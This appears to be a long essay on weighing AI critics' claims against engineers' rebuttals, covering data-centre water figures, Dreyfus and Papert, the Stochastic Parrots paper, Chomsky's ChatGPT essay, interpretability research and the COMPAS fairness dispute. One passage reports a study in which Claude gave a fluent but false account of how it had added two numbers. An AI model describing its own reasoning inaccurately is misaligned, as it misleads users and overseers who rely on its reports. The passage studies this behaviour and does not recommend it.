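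She had divided the data centre's annual water figure by the residents'. Google's environmental filing listed 169 litres of drinking water a second for the data centre, which is 5.33 billion litres a year. A government document listed the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres. The first annual figure is 1,045 times the second.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, checked the smaller number by dividing it among the residents. Each would have had about 0.16 litres a day for all uses, less than a glass of water. An average Chilean gets about 180 litres a day from the municipal supply. Masley guessed that somebody had recorded cubic metres as litres, which would make the number 1,000 times too small.

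Hao and Masley then discussed the figure in the comments on his blog. Hao said it came from a freedom-of-information request to the municipal water service. It had seemed strange to her too, so a Chilean colleague had asked the service whether it had used the wrong unit, but the service never replied. Other Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute corroborated the figure, and Hao printed it. Masley cited another official document showing that the wider water system supplied 54.1 million cubic metres in the same year. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of that, which matches Hao's number almost exactly if the unit is cubic metres.

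Corroboration was the weak point, because the people Hao consulted may have relied on the same document. If they did, their agreement added no evidence. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* makes a similar comparison. It puts the proposed data centre's water use at 7.6 million litres a day and describes this as roughly what the community uses in a year. On the corrected figures, 7.6 million litres is about half of what the residents used in a day.

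In a correction published in December 2025, Hao (2025) confirms that the document gave the figure in litres when it should have been in cubic metres, accepts that checking the number against common sense would have caught the error, and takes full responsibility. The correct ratio is 1.045, not 1,045. The book now says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley added a note to his post commending her.

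They still disagree about the other number, 169 litres a second, which is the most that Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley points out that a Google site in Oregon with the same limit used about a fifth of it, and thinks the Chilean site would have needed roughly a million gallons a day. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed how far to discount the limit for an unbuilt site, and that companies can ask for more water later. In Spain, Amazon asked for 48% more for three existing data centres. One site in Oregon is weak evidence for a discount, but readers should know that Hao's sentence compares the data centre's limit with the residents' actual use.

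Accurate percentages can also leave different impressions depending on the comparison. At its ceiling, the data centre would have used 105% as much water as the residents of Cerrillos, but just under 10% of what the whole system supplied to some 650,000 people. On Masley's estimate of normal use, it would have used about 3% of the system's supply. Masley also made an arithmetic error, converting 3.8 million litres a day to 1.767 billion litres a year instead of 1.39 billion. Correcting it lowers his 3% to 2.6%, which slightly helps his case, and it would be silly to dismiss him for the mistake.

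The correction removes the most startling figure from Hao's chapter, but the residents still have reason to object. They objected to a company taking a large amount of drinking water from their public supply during a drought, and the data centre may use as much as they do. One commenter on Masley's blog found the corrected figure more worrying, because the town's own use would barely affect a source that could supply a thousand times as much. Hydrologists would have to determine whether the supply could have met the extra demand, since neither figure shows this.

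Hao's second correction concerned the whole industry's water use. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Water that a power station takes from a river and returns counts as withdrawn, but only water that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates, counts as consumed. The researchers she cited had projected withdrawals of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, which matches her figure when converted to gallons, and consumption of 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much. Hao changed "consume" to "use". Masley calculates that only about 3% of the water withdrawn would be drinking water.

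### What a prompt uses now

Since these disputes began, some companies have published figures for single prompts. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Google counted the chips, the computers around them, machines idle in reserve and the data centre's overheads. Counting little more than the active chips would have given about 0.10 watt-hours, so Google did not choose the most flattering method. It left out training, users' own devices and the networks outside its control.

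Google's water figure covers cooling at the data centre but leaves out water used at power stations. Masley notes that on average only about 15% of the water AI consumes in the United States is used on site. If that held for Google, the full amount would be nearer 2 millilitres. Elsworth and colleagues also list other companies' figures. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 watt-hours and 0.3 millilitres for an average ChatGPT prompt without saying how they were measured. In a peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment, the French company Mistral gave 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of one), over 170 times Google's figure. Much of the difference probably comes from what each company counted.

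Readers don't need to know which is right to judge the claim that people should feel guilty about asking a chatbot questions. At Mistral's figure, a hundred prompts a day would use 4.5 litres of water. Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that an average American's way of life consumes 422 gallons a day, or about 1,600 litres. Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that he knew of no major researcher who thought individual chatbot use added up to something worrying. He seems to be right about ordinary text prompts. But the figures don't cover making videos, and we can't infer much about the heaviest users from a median.

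Residents of a place like Cerrillos also can't use per-prompt figures to work out what a data centre would do to their water supply. At 0.26 millilitres per prompt, the water Google was allowed to use there would have been enough to cool about 56 billion prompts a day. But a data centre also does other work, and its local effect depends on how much water it draws in total, the season and the state of the source.

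National totals can mislead in the same way. By Masley's figures, American data centres, which mostly served the ordinary internet, used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national consumption. This is good evidence against the claim that AI is draining the country, but poor evidence about any one town. Different sources may also count different water. Masley's total is 276 to 345 billion litres a year for the United States alone, while the Heinrich Böll Foundation reports a Greenpeace estimate of 239 billion litres for data centres in 2024, apparently worldwide. Presumably only one total includes water used by power stations. Greenpeace expects its total to reach 664 billion litres by 2030, so concern about growth does not depend on any of the mistakes above.

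Engineers who object to the thousandfold error need to check companies' favourable numbers in the same way. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and showed no detailed calculation. Google commissioned a later report that repeated the number.

### When the critic could not have known

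Patterson and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that the faulty estimates were "understandable given the lack of access to internal information". That is the right attitude, since an avoidable error is a stronger reason to dismiss a critic than one made because someone withheld information.

One reason is that a careless error is some evidence that the critic was careless elsewhere, while an error that a careful person would also have made is little evidence of that. The other is that a company would gain by publishing less if it could discredit its critics by pointing to mistakes that its own secrecy had caused. The rule preserves the critic's credibility, but the number is still wrong, and ignorance no longer excuses anyone who attributes 284 tonnes to that search.

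By her own account, Hao could have avoided her unit error. The water service mislabeled the figure and didn't reply to her, but dividing by the population would have exposed the problem. The dispute over the ceiling is different because it depends on how much water the site was expected to use, which Masley concedes he doesn't know and Google could have disclosed. Strubell and colleagues' error falls between these two cases. They could have found the proxy task by reading Google's paper more closely, or by asking why their own table implied such an enormous difference between two chips, but they could not have looked up the TPU's power draw.

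In a slide presentation, Patterson (2023) suggested that people check such results with the original authors before publishing. That is good advice when the authors will answer, but a critic who gets no reply should say so in print. Hao asked the right question about the unit, but she didn't mention in the sentence she published that she had doubted the figure and got no reply.

Critics can often make an honest estimate when information is missing, so the gap doesn't justify using an arbitrary number. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) describes a method for estimating training emissions from incomplete records. In tests on the most poorly documented models, 90% of its estimates were off by no more than about a factor of two. A critic can publish a range like that, list the assumptions, and say which undisclosed figure would narrow it.

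Critics will need such methods for some time. Of the more than two million entries on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, fewer than 0.2% disclose any environmental footprint. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct disclosure among notable models peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's releases, and then fell sharply. An engineer who says a critic's estimate is wrong may well be telling the truth. But if the engineer's employer won't release the real figure, outsiders can't check the claim and are entitled to keep using the best estimate they have.

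## Check claims about what machines cannot do

A statement about what computers can't do may be true when a critic writes it and false a year later. Much ethical criticism depends on such statements. Suppose a patients' group writes that a hospital shouldn't let a chatbot decide who sees a doctor first, because a chatbot can't tell what a frightened person means. An engineer may answer that the group is describing the chatbots of 2022. To judge who is right, a reader has to work out what the group means by this and then check whether current chatbots can do it.

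### Turning "cannot" into a test

The group may mean that the chatbot will misjudge how urgent a case is, which the hospital can test. It could take written accounts from a few hundred past patients whose diagnoses it knows, including people who played down their symptoms or described them oddly, and ask both the chatbot and its triage nurses to rank them by urgency. If the chatbot missed more of the emergencies, the group would be right. The hospital would have to test the chatbot it meant to buy, because a cheap model may fail where the best one succeeds. It would also need unpublished accounts, because a model may have learned published cases together with their answers. And it should date the result, since the next version might do better or worse.

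The group may mean instead that a chatbot has no idea what fear is, and so doesn't understand the patient however well it ranks the cases. No score could settle this conceptual claim, because it depends on what counts as understanding. The claim could still matter, for instance to someone who thinks hospitals owe frightened people a human listener. But a critic who says that no performance would ever demonstrate understanding can't also predict that the chatbot will miss heart attacks because it doesn't understand.

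Critics often say "cannot" when a weaker claim would be enough. A single success refutes the claim that a machine can't do something, but the hospital needs to know how often the machine fails. If the chatbot recognised 19 out of 20 emergencies, the engineer would have refuted the group's claim, but the group would still have a good case unless the nurses did no better. Similarly, a screenshot of a silly answer shows that a model can fail, but not how often.

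### Dreyfus against the digital computer

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these predictions with existing programs. He reported that a chess program Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, with little result. In every field Dreyfus looked at, researchers had an early success and then ran into unexpected difficulties.

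Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common cause. The programs of the time needed every fact and rule spelled out, and people don't think that way. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but would also take into account that the jockey had just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. He argued that people avoid this problem because they keep countless possibilities at the edge of their attention without examining them. They can also pick out what is essential in a problem and leave other things vague. A chess player defines "danger" only as precisely as the position requires. A program that kept refining its definition would go in circles, because whether one piece is in danger depends indirectly on which pieces are in danger.

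He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He said digital computers could handle two of them, rote association and simple formal systems such as checkers, but could manage complex formal systems such as chess only to a small extent. The fourth area, everyday activities such as using language, was "totally intractable". Significant progress in the last two areas would require a different kind of computer, and the brain was the only existing prototype. In 1972 he expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He traced the field's optimism to four assumptions: that the brain works with something like on-off switches, that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, that people can put all knowledge into formal terms, and that the world consists of independent facts. He said researchers treated these assumptions as axioms, when they were hypotheses that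 the research itself would have to test.

Most AI researchers did not reply to Dreyfus, which Philip Agre later attributed partly to how the field trained its members to think. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by examining every item in turn. Dreyfus also ignored quantities and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the weak machines of the first decade.

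Papert's best illustration is the contrast between checkers and chess, which Dreyfus had put in different areas. A chess position allows about 30 legal moves on average and a checkers position about 7, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 729 million sequences in chess and 118,000 in checkers. This is a large difference, but one of degree, and programmers can reduce it by using faster machines or skipping implausible moves. Papert also showed that Dreyfus had changed his standard. Dreyfus objected that a machine that ignored some factors would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but every intelligent person also sometimes does worse than another intelligent person.

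In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from his paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about the sentence, which begins with "still" and comes from a survey of existing programs. Papert had a better response than the newsletter's joke. He argued that if Mac Hack counted as a significant development, Dreyfus's method for finding the limits of computers had failed in a case that anyone could check. If it didn't count because the program was no world champion, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be better than nearly all people, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary ones.

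Judged claim by claim, Dreyfus did better than his defeat suggests. He was right to doubt Simon's dates, because no computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, forty years after the prediction. On timing, the expert was more wrong than the philosopher who doubted him. But Dreyfus was wrong about what chess requires. IBM's Deep Blue, which won in 1997, was a digital computer that examined some 200 million positions a second and had none of the human abilities he thought the game called for.

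Dreyfus's claims about language and perception were half right. Papert was right that someone's inability to imagine a set of rules doesn't show that none exists. But from the 1980s many of the researchers looking for such rules gave up, and by the early 1990s few still assumed that human thought consists mainly of manipulating symbols. They seem to have learned this more from their own failed programs than from Dreyfus. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted the school of AI that relied on logic with a rival school that relied on statistics and learning and tried to simulate neurons. The rival school's methods now dominate. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that people usually teach everyday skills by example, and that those who learn them don't consult rules. That is also a fair description of how neural networks learn. But neural networks run on digital computers,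 so Dreyfus was wrong to treat good evidence against one way of programming computers as evidence about what computers can do in general.

In the lecture notes *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (May 2024) returned to the four fields that Dreyfus had called stagnant: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He concluded that systems based on neural networks outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving. This may overstate how good machine translation is, and the conclusion about problem solving soon needed revising. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Researchers have since turned to harder tests made from research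 mathematics. A critic who cited Wollowski's notes to say that machines are poor at solving problems would be relying on old results, the mistake that Papert found in Dreyfus's bibliography, which consisted almost entirely of early experiments.

### Five claims in one paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that preceded Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, asked whether language models could be too big. It makes several claims, which people tend to attack or defend all together. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. Mitchell appears on the published version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits three further contributors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and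 Ben Hutchinson, also researchers at Google. An engineer could still think the paper was wrong, but the people who wrote it had worked on the technology.

Their first claim is that poor communities would suffer most from the emissions caused by training large models, while benefiting least from models that mainly served English speakers. The computing used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Their second claim is that developers were collecting more text than anyone could document. Researchers who examined the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Their third claim is that models absorb prejudices from such text and can amplify them. BERT, a Google model, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

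The fourth claim, which gave the paper its title, is that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). The last claim is that readers look for meaning and intention in any fluent text and may therefore trust a machine when they shouldn't. Israeli police, for instance, arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

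Google objected to a draft. Jeff Dean, who then ran its AI research, told staff in December 2020 that the draft ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work on making them more efficient, and bias but not recent work on reducing it.

If Dean was right, the omissions weaken the paper's claims about cost and bias, but the obvious remedy is to add the missing work. He had a point on cost, because the paper repeats the faulty 284-tonne estimate for Google's architecture search. But Google's researchers published their correction in April 2021, a month after the paper appeared. The final version also describes several ways of shrinking models and tools for measuring their energy use. The paper's main argument about bias is that automated measures of it are themselves unreliable and that an auditor has to know beforehand which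 groups to check. The existence of methods for reducing bias doesn't answer that argument. Dean's objection, as he stated it, doesn't concern the paper's points about undocumented data, meaning or misplaced trust.

Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing, endorsed most of the paper but made a deeper criticism. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he argued that the paper was wrong to focus on size. A small model trained on bad text can be just as racist and hard to interpret as a large one, and some models with more parameters need less computing than models with fewer. He worried that people would conclude that small models were safe.

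Goldberg is right that bias doesn't require size, and largely right about parameters and cost, so his objection counts against the paper's title and much of its framing. His objection is weaker against the claim about documentation. The paper says a data set is too big when its makers can't afford to document it, though Goldberg wrote that it never explains why training data can be too big. A reader replying to his piece added that size can also matter to interpretation. If a model with 100 parameters wrote as well as GPT-3, specialists could probably work out how.

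Goldberg also thought that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" presented a political opinion as fact. He took it to argue that models should use language as people ought to use it. He thought a model of actual language should include slurs, if only because a filter trained without them can't recognise them. He later added that others read the passage as a list of risks for a careful user to consider, and that he could accept most of it on that reading. The wording supports that reading, since the paper describes what may follow if someone puts a model's output into the world. The paper also says that building a definition of offensive speech into software is "necessarily political", because any definition will agree with some people's views and not with others. That acknowledges much of what Goldberg said was missing, although the paper does take a side.

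Neither Dean's objection nor Goldberg's refutes the claims about meaning and trust, and Goldberg wasn't trying to refute them. The claim about meaning became the famous one, and the progress of the next five years is most relevant to it.

### Chomsky's stubborn John

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* appeared in the New York Times on 8 March 2023. The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts wrote it with Jeffrey Watumull, who directed AI work at a technology company. They argued that language models are fundamentally unlike minds because they find patterns in data instead of looking for explanations.

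One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. Without the final "to", it means that John won't talk to anyone. The authors wrote that a machine learning program might well confuse the two, because it would rely on resemblance to sentences such as "John ate", where the missing object is something John ate. They didn't report testing this. Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT reported that it gave the right meaning, as did GPT-4, which OpenAI released six days after the essay.

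The example, then, failed as a prediction almost at once, and an engineer was entitled to say so. But this was weaker evidence that the model understood grammar than many engineers supposed. Chomsky had used the sentence in his work since the 1980s, so the training data may have contained several linguists' explanations of it. A better test would use pairs of sentences that nobody had written about. "The landlord is too evasive to negotiate with" and "the landlord is too evasive to negotiate" differ in the same way, and anyone can write fifty such pairs in an afternoon. If a model explained nearly all of them correctly, it would be hard to argue that it had only memorised one answer. The essay's example of real thinking has the same weakness. The example goes beyond predicting that a dropped apple will fall and includes the claim that it would not have fallen but for gravity. A chatbot could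 produce that claim in 2023, but it could have taken it from a textbook.

Linguists think people cannot learn some kinds of grammar, such as rules that depend on counting words. In the essay, Chomsky and his co-authors also claim that language models learn these impossible languages as well as possible ones. A model's correct answers do not refute this claim. If it were true, a model could speak perfect English and still not help explain why children find English learnable. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) tested the claim by training small models on ordinary English and on altered versions. Some versions had the words shuffled or reversed, and others had a grammatical marker placed a fixed number of words away. The models learned ordinary English more easily. This is limited evidence against the essay's claim, because the models were small and all the invented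 languages were variations on English.

"The False Promise of ChatGPT" quotes ChatGPT declining to give a moral opinion on whether people should make Mars habitable, and compares its evasions to the banality of evil. The essay also acknowledges that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial subjects. The example is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's decision, which the company could reverse in its next release, than of what a language model can do.

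### What a score leaves open

The parrot paper's argument about meaning comes from an earlier one by Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. After listening for a long time, it learns to imitate one of them well enough to fool the other. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. Later she asks for help fending off a bear. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has encountered only the signals and never the things they stand for. They argued that language models likewise can't learn meaning, because they learn from the form of language alone.

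Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction. In an appendix, they showed GPT-2 failing to complete "three plus five equals" sensibly and suggested that a model trained only on text would not learn arithmetic. Later models did learn it. The octopus thought experiment is harder to test because the result depends so much on what the islanders had talked about before. After years of hearing them discuss ropes, levers and fruit, the octopus might well have something sensible to suggest about the catapult, but if they had exchanged only pleasantries, even a person in its place would fail.

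In 2021 Bender and colleagues could at least cite experiments. They wrote in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that models did well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues, and that this success disappeared when researchers removed the clues. In one experiment they cited, BERT scored 77% on questions about arguments, three points below the average untrained person. Its score fell to about chance after researchers added a negated copy of each question with the answer reversed, so that words such as "not" no longer gave the answer away. This is a good way to test claims about understanding, and critics should keep using it. But BERT was already more than two years old when the paper appeared, and anyone who cites the result against a current model needs to repeat the experiment on that model.

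Arguments that rely on a model having only ever seen text also need a new premise, because training has changed. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase "stochastic parrot" described models that had learned only to continue text, and that today's models are nothing like them. Predicting the next word is still one stage of training, but in later stages developers reward models for answers that people prefer, for correct solutions and for programs that run. It is debatable whether feedback from a crashed program gives a model access to meaning, but it certainly gives the model more than the form of language.

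Researchers can also look inside a language model to help assess Bender and colleagues' claim that its text is not grounded in any model of the world. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Asked for a rhyming couplet, the model represented a possible rhyme, "rabbit", before writing the line that ended with it. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

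These experiments are better evidence than a test score because the researchers changed something inside the model and the answer changed as they expected. They count strongly against the idea that a model only stitches together phrases it has seen. They don't show that the model has a detailed or accurate picture of the world. The researchers work for the company that sells the model, and they said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

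"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports a finding that supports the critics. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes side by side, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying. The explanation was fluent and plausible, but it did not describe what the model had done. A user who believed it would have been misled in the way that Bender and colleagues warned about, even though the sum was right.

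The same caution applies to Christopher Olah's statement at the Vatican that models have internal states which functionally mirror joy and fear. Researchers can test the functional claim by checking whether a state arises in the situations that frighten people and whether it changes what the model does. But neither Olah's experiments nor the pope's assurance that machines feel nothing settles whether the model feels anything.

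The critics have since narrowed or restated their position in different ways. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, says the phrase names an error of reasoning in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that language models, which produce fluent language, are intelligent. She distinguishes language models from the AI systems that companies build around them, and does not call those systems stochastic parrots. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* welcomes the warning but doubts that the phrase originally meant this. The 2021 paper gives some support to both readings. It spends several paragraphs on readers who find meaning where there is none, but the sentence that introduces the parrot describes the machine.

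The same post argues that "stochastic parrot" now stands for several separate arguments, some of which have been refuted, and that critics keep them together because doing so is useful to them. That seems true of much popular usage, but less true of the people who coined the phrase. When Bender (2025) summarised the paper's risks in a lecture, she listed environmental and financial costs, undocumented data full of dominant viewpoints, and machines that reproduce oppression and mislead people. None of these is a prediction that machines will fail at some task, so an engineer can't rebut them by citing a mathematics score.

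Other critics have dropped the stochastic parrot image for some purposes. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* favours "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which several models work together and act through other software, and speaking of "stochastic flocks" instead. Bender has moved towards criticising the vocabulary. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes, because such words hide the limitations of what they call probabilistic automation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, "AI cannot reason" is as badly formed as "AI can reason", and both critics and engineers would have to name the system and the task.

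That is good practice whatever one thinks of her argument. An objection to a verb also doesn't show how many emergencies the hospital's chatbot will miss. If the patients' group followed Bender and Inie's advice and wrote that a probabilistic system "outputs text that nurses would judge inappropriate" instead of "misunderstands patients", the hospital would still have to run the test.

Improvements in models do not affect one part of the 2021 argument. In a footnote, the authors distinguish a model steered towards a topic from a speaker who means what they say. They propose asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output. Unlike a chatbot, a nurse who tells a patient to wait can explain the decision to an inquiry and lose her licence for it. The patients' group could therefore accept every test result and still ask who at the hospital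 will be accountable if the chatbot misses an emergency.

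## Test the technical rebuttal as strictly as the criticism

Suppose the patients' group says that the hospital's chatbot will miss emergencies, and an engineer replies that the chatbot judges urgency correctly for 95% of patients. If one patient in twenty has an emergency, a chatbot that told everyone to wait would also be right for 95% of them. The engineer's figure may be accurate, but it doesn't measure how many emergencies the chatbot misses.

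A reader can check a technical reply by asking whether it addresses the same quantity as the criticism, the same use of the system and the same people. The engineer's reply addresses a different quantity. It would also address a different use if the figure came from a trial in which nurses reviewed every answer but the hospital planned to use the system without that review, and different people if the trial had left out patients who speak little English. A reply that fails the check can still be true, and it may correct something else the critic said.

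### One risk score, two ways to count its errors

COMPAS is a program that estimates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, sells it to American courts and other criminal justice agencies. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They then looked up who was arrested again within two years, counted those people as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

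| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |

The dispute turned on four percentages that anyone can work out from these counts:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffended. It was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.
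- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did *not* reoffend whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. It was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who *did* reoffend whom COMPAS had rated low risk. It was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated higher risk who went on to reoffend. It was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

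ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk.

Northpointe answered with a 37-page paper that relied on the last figure. A higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, so the company considered the test unbiased. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company also made the dismissal that this report is about, describing predictive modelling as a specialised field whose proper use requires "a solid understanding" of its techniques. Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, sided with the company, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

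ProPublica's criticism and Northpointe's reply were each right about a different quantity. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who had not reoffended had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated how many of the people COMPAS had flagged reoffended. A judge needs Northpointe's figure, because the judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. A defendant who has no intention of reoffending would care more about ProPublica's. The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar point to ProPublica, saying that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

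### Why the error rates differed

The company's second, better argument was that unequal error rates naturally result from applying an unbiased score to groups that differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out how far this is true.

Her result follows from counting. Among black defendants, 1,901 people reoffended, and COMPAS rated 72% of them higher risk, which is 1,369 people. Since the PPV was 63%, the other 37% of higher-risk ratings were false alarms, so there were 37 false alarms for every 63 correct ratings. That makes about 805 false alarms. Dividing them by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend gives the FPR, 45%. For any group, the same steps give

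FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

With the rounded percentages, the formula gives:

- Black defendants: (0.51 / 0.49) × (0.37 / 0.63) × 0.72 = 0.44
- White defendants: (0.39 / 0.61) × (0.41 / 0.59) × 0.52 = 0.23

The exact counts give 0.45 and 0.23.

Suppose an engineer adjusted the score until both groups had the same PPV and the same FNR. The second and third factors would be the same for both groups, but the first would still be 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. The FPR for black defendants would therefore be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants. The two FPRs could be equal only if the score never raised a false alarm or never identified a reoffender.

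Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions. Among people given a 30% risk, for example, 30% should reoffend in each group. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should the people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge estimating risks without a computer.

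An engineer can therefore rightly reject a demand that COMPAS equalise everything, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But this only partly defends COMPAS, because the formula shows that some imbalance had to exist, not that it had to be this large. The black false positive rate was 1.9 times the white one, rather than 1.6 times, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

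The impossibility result also doesn't excuse a poor predictor, because a more accurate score would make fewer errors. If the PPV were 90% and the FNR 10% in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 11% and 6%. The ratio between them would be as bad as before, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Someone still has to decide which measure to equalise. Chouldechova describes three options, including two that keep the PPV equal. A designer could lower the black FPR to match the white one, but the FNR for black defendants would then rise from 28% to around 70%, so the score would rate most future reoffenders in that group low risk. A designer could instead equalise the FNR, which would leave the FPRs unequal.

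The remaining option is to equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. If both groups had COMPAS's error rates for defendants overall (an FPR of 32% and an FNR of 37%), a higher-risk rating would mean a 67% chance of reoffending for a black defendant and a 56% chance for a white one. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a score means different things for different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. A designer might also need a separate cutoff for each race, and many people would call it discrimination to give two people with identical scores different ratings.

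The right choice depends partly on the use. Suppose a higher-risk rating meant a year in jail and a low-risk rating meant none. With a gap of 21 percentage points between the false positive rates, black defendants who were never going to reoffend would spend an extra two and a half months in jail, on average. If the rating led to an offer of drug treatment instead, the same gap would mean that more of them received help. Some agencies use risk scores to decide whom to help, so a vendor could honestly defend a score for one use while a critic honestly objected to another.

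Philosophers disagree about the measures as well. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that a group's false positive rate depends on who is in the group. Suppose a score treats any two people with the same criminal record alike. If one group contains more people who have long records but will not reoffend, it will have a higher false positive rate, even though the score ignores race. A critic could answer that long records partly reflect where the police patrol, or that this explanation does little for a person whom a judge wrongly detains. Chouldechova, who did the mathematics, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

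Both sides also assumed that anyone arrested again had committed a new crime and that anyone not arrested had not. Chouldechova warns that police never identify many offenders, citing FBI figures that they solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from the other, the true base rates may be closer together than 51% and 39%, and every figure in the dispute could be misleading.

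### Errors in the replies to the replies

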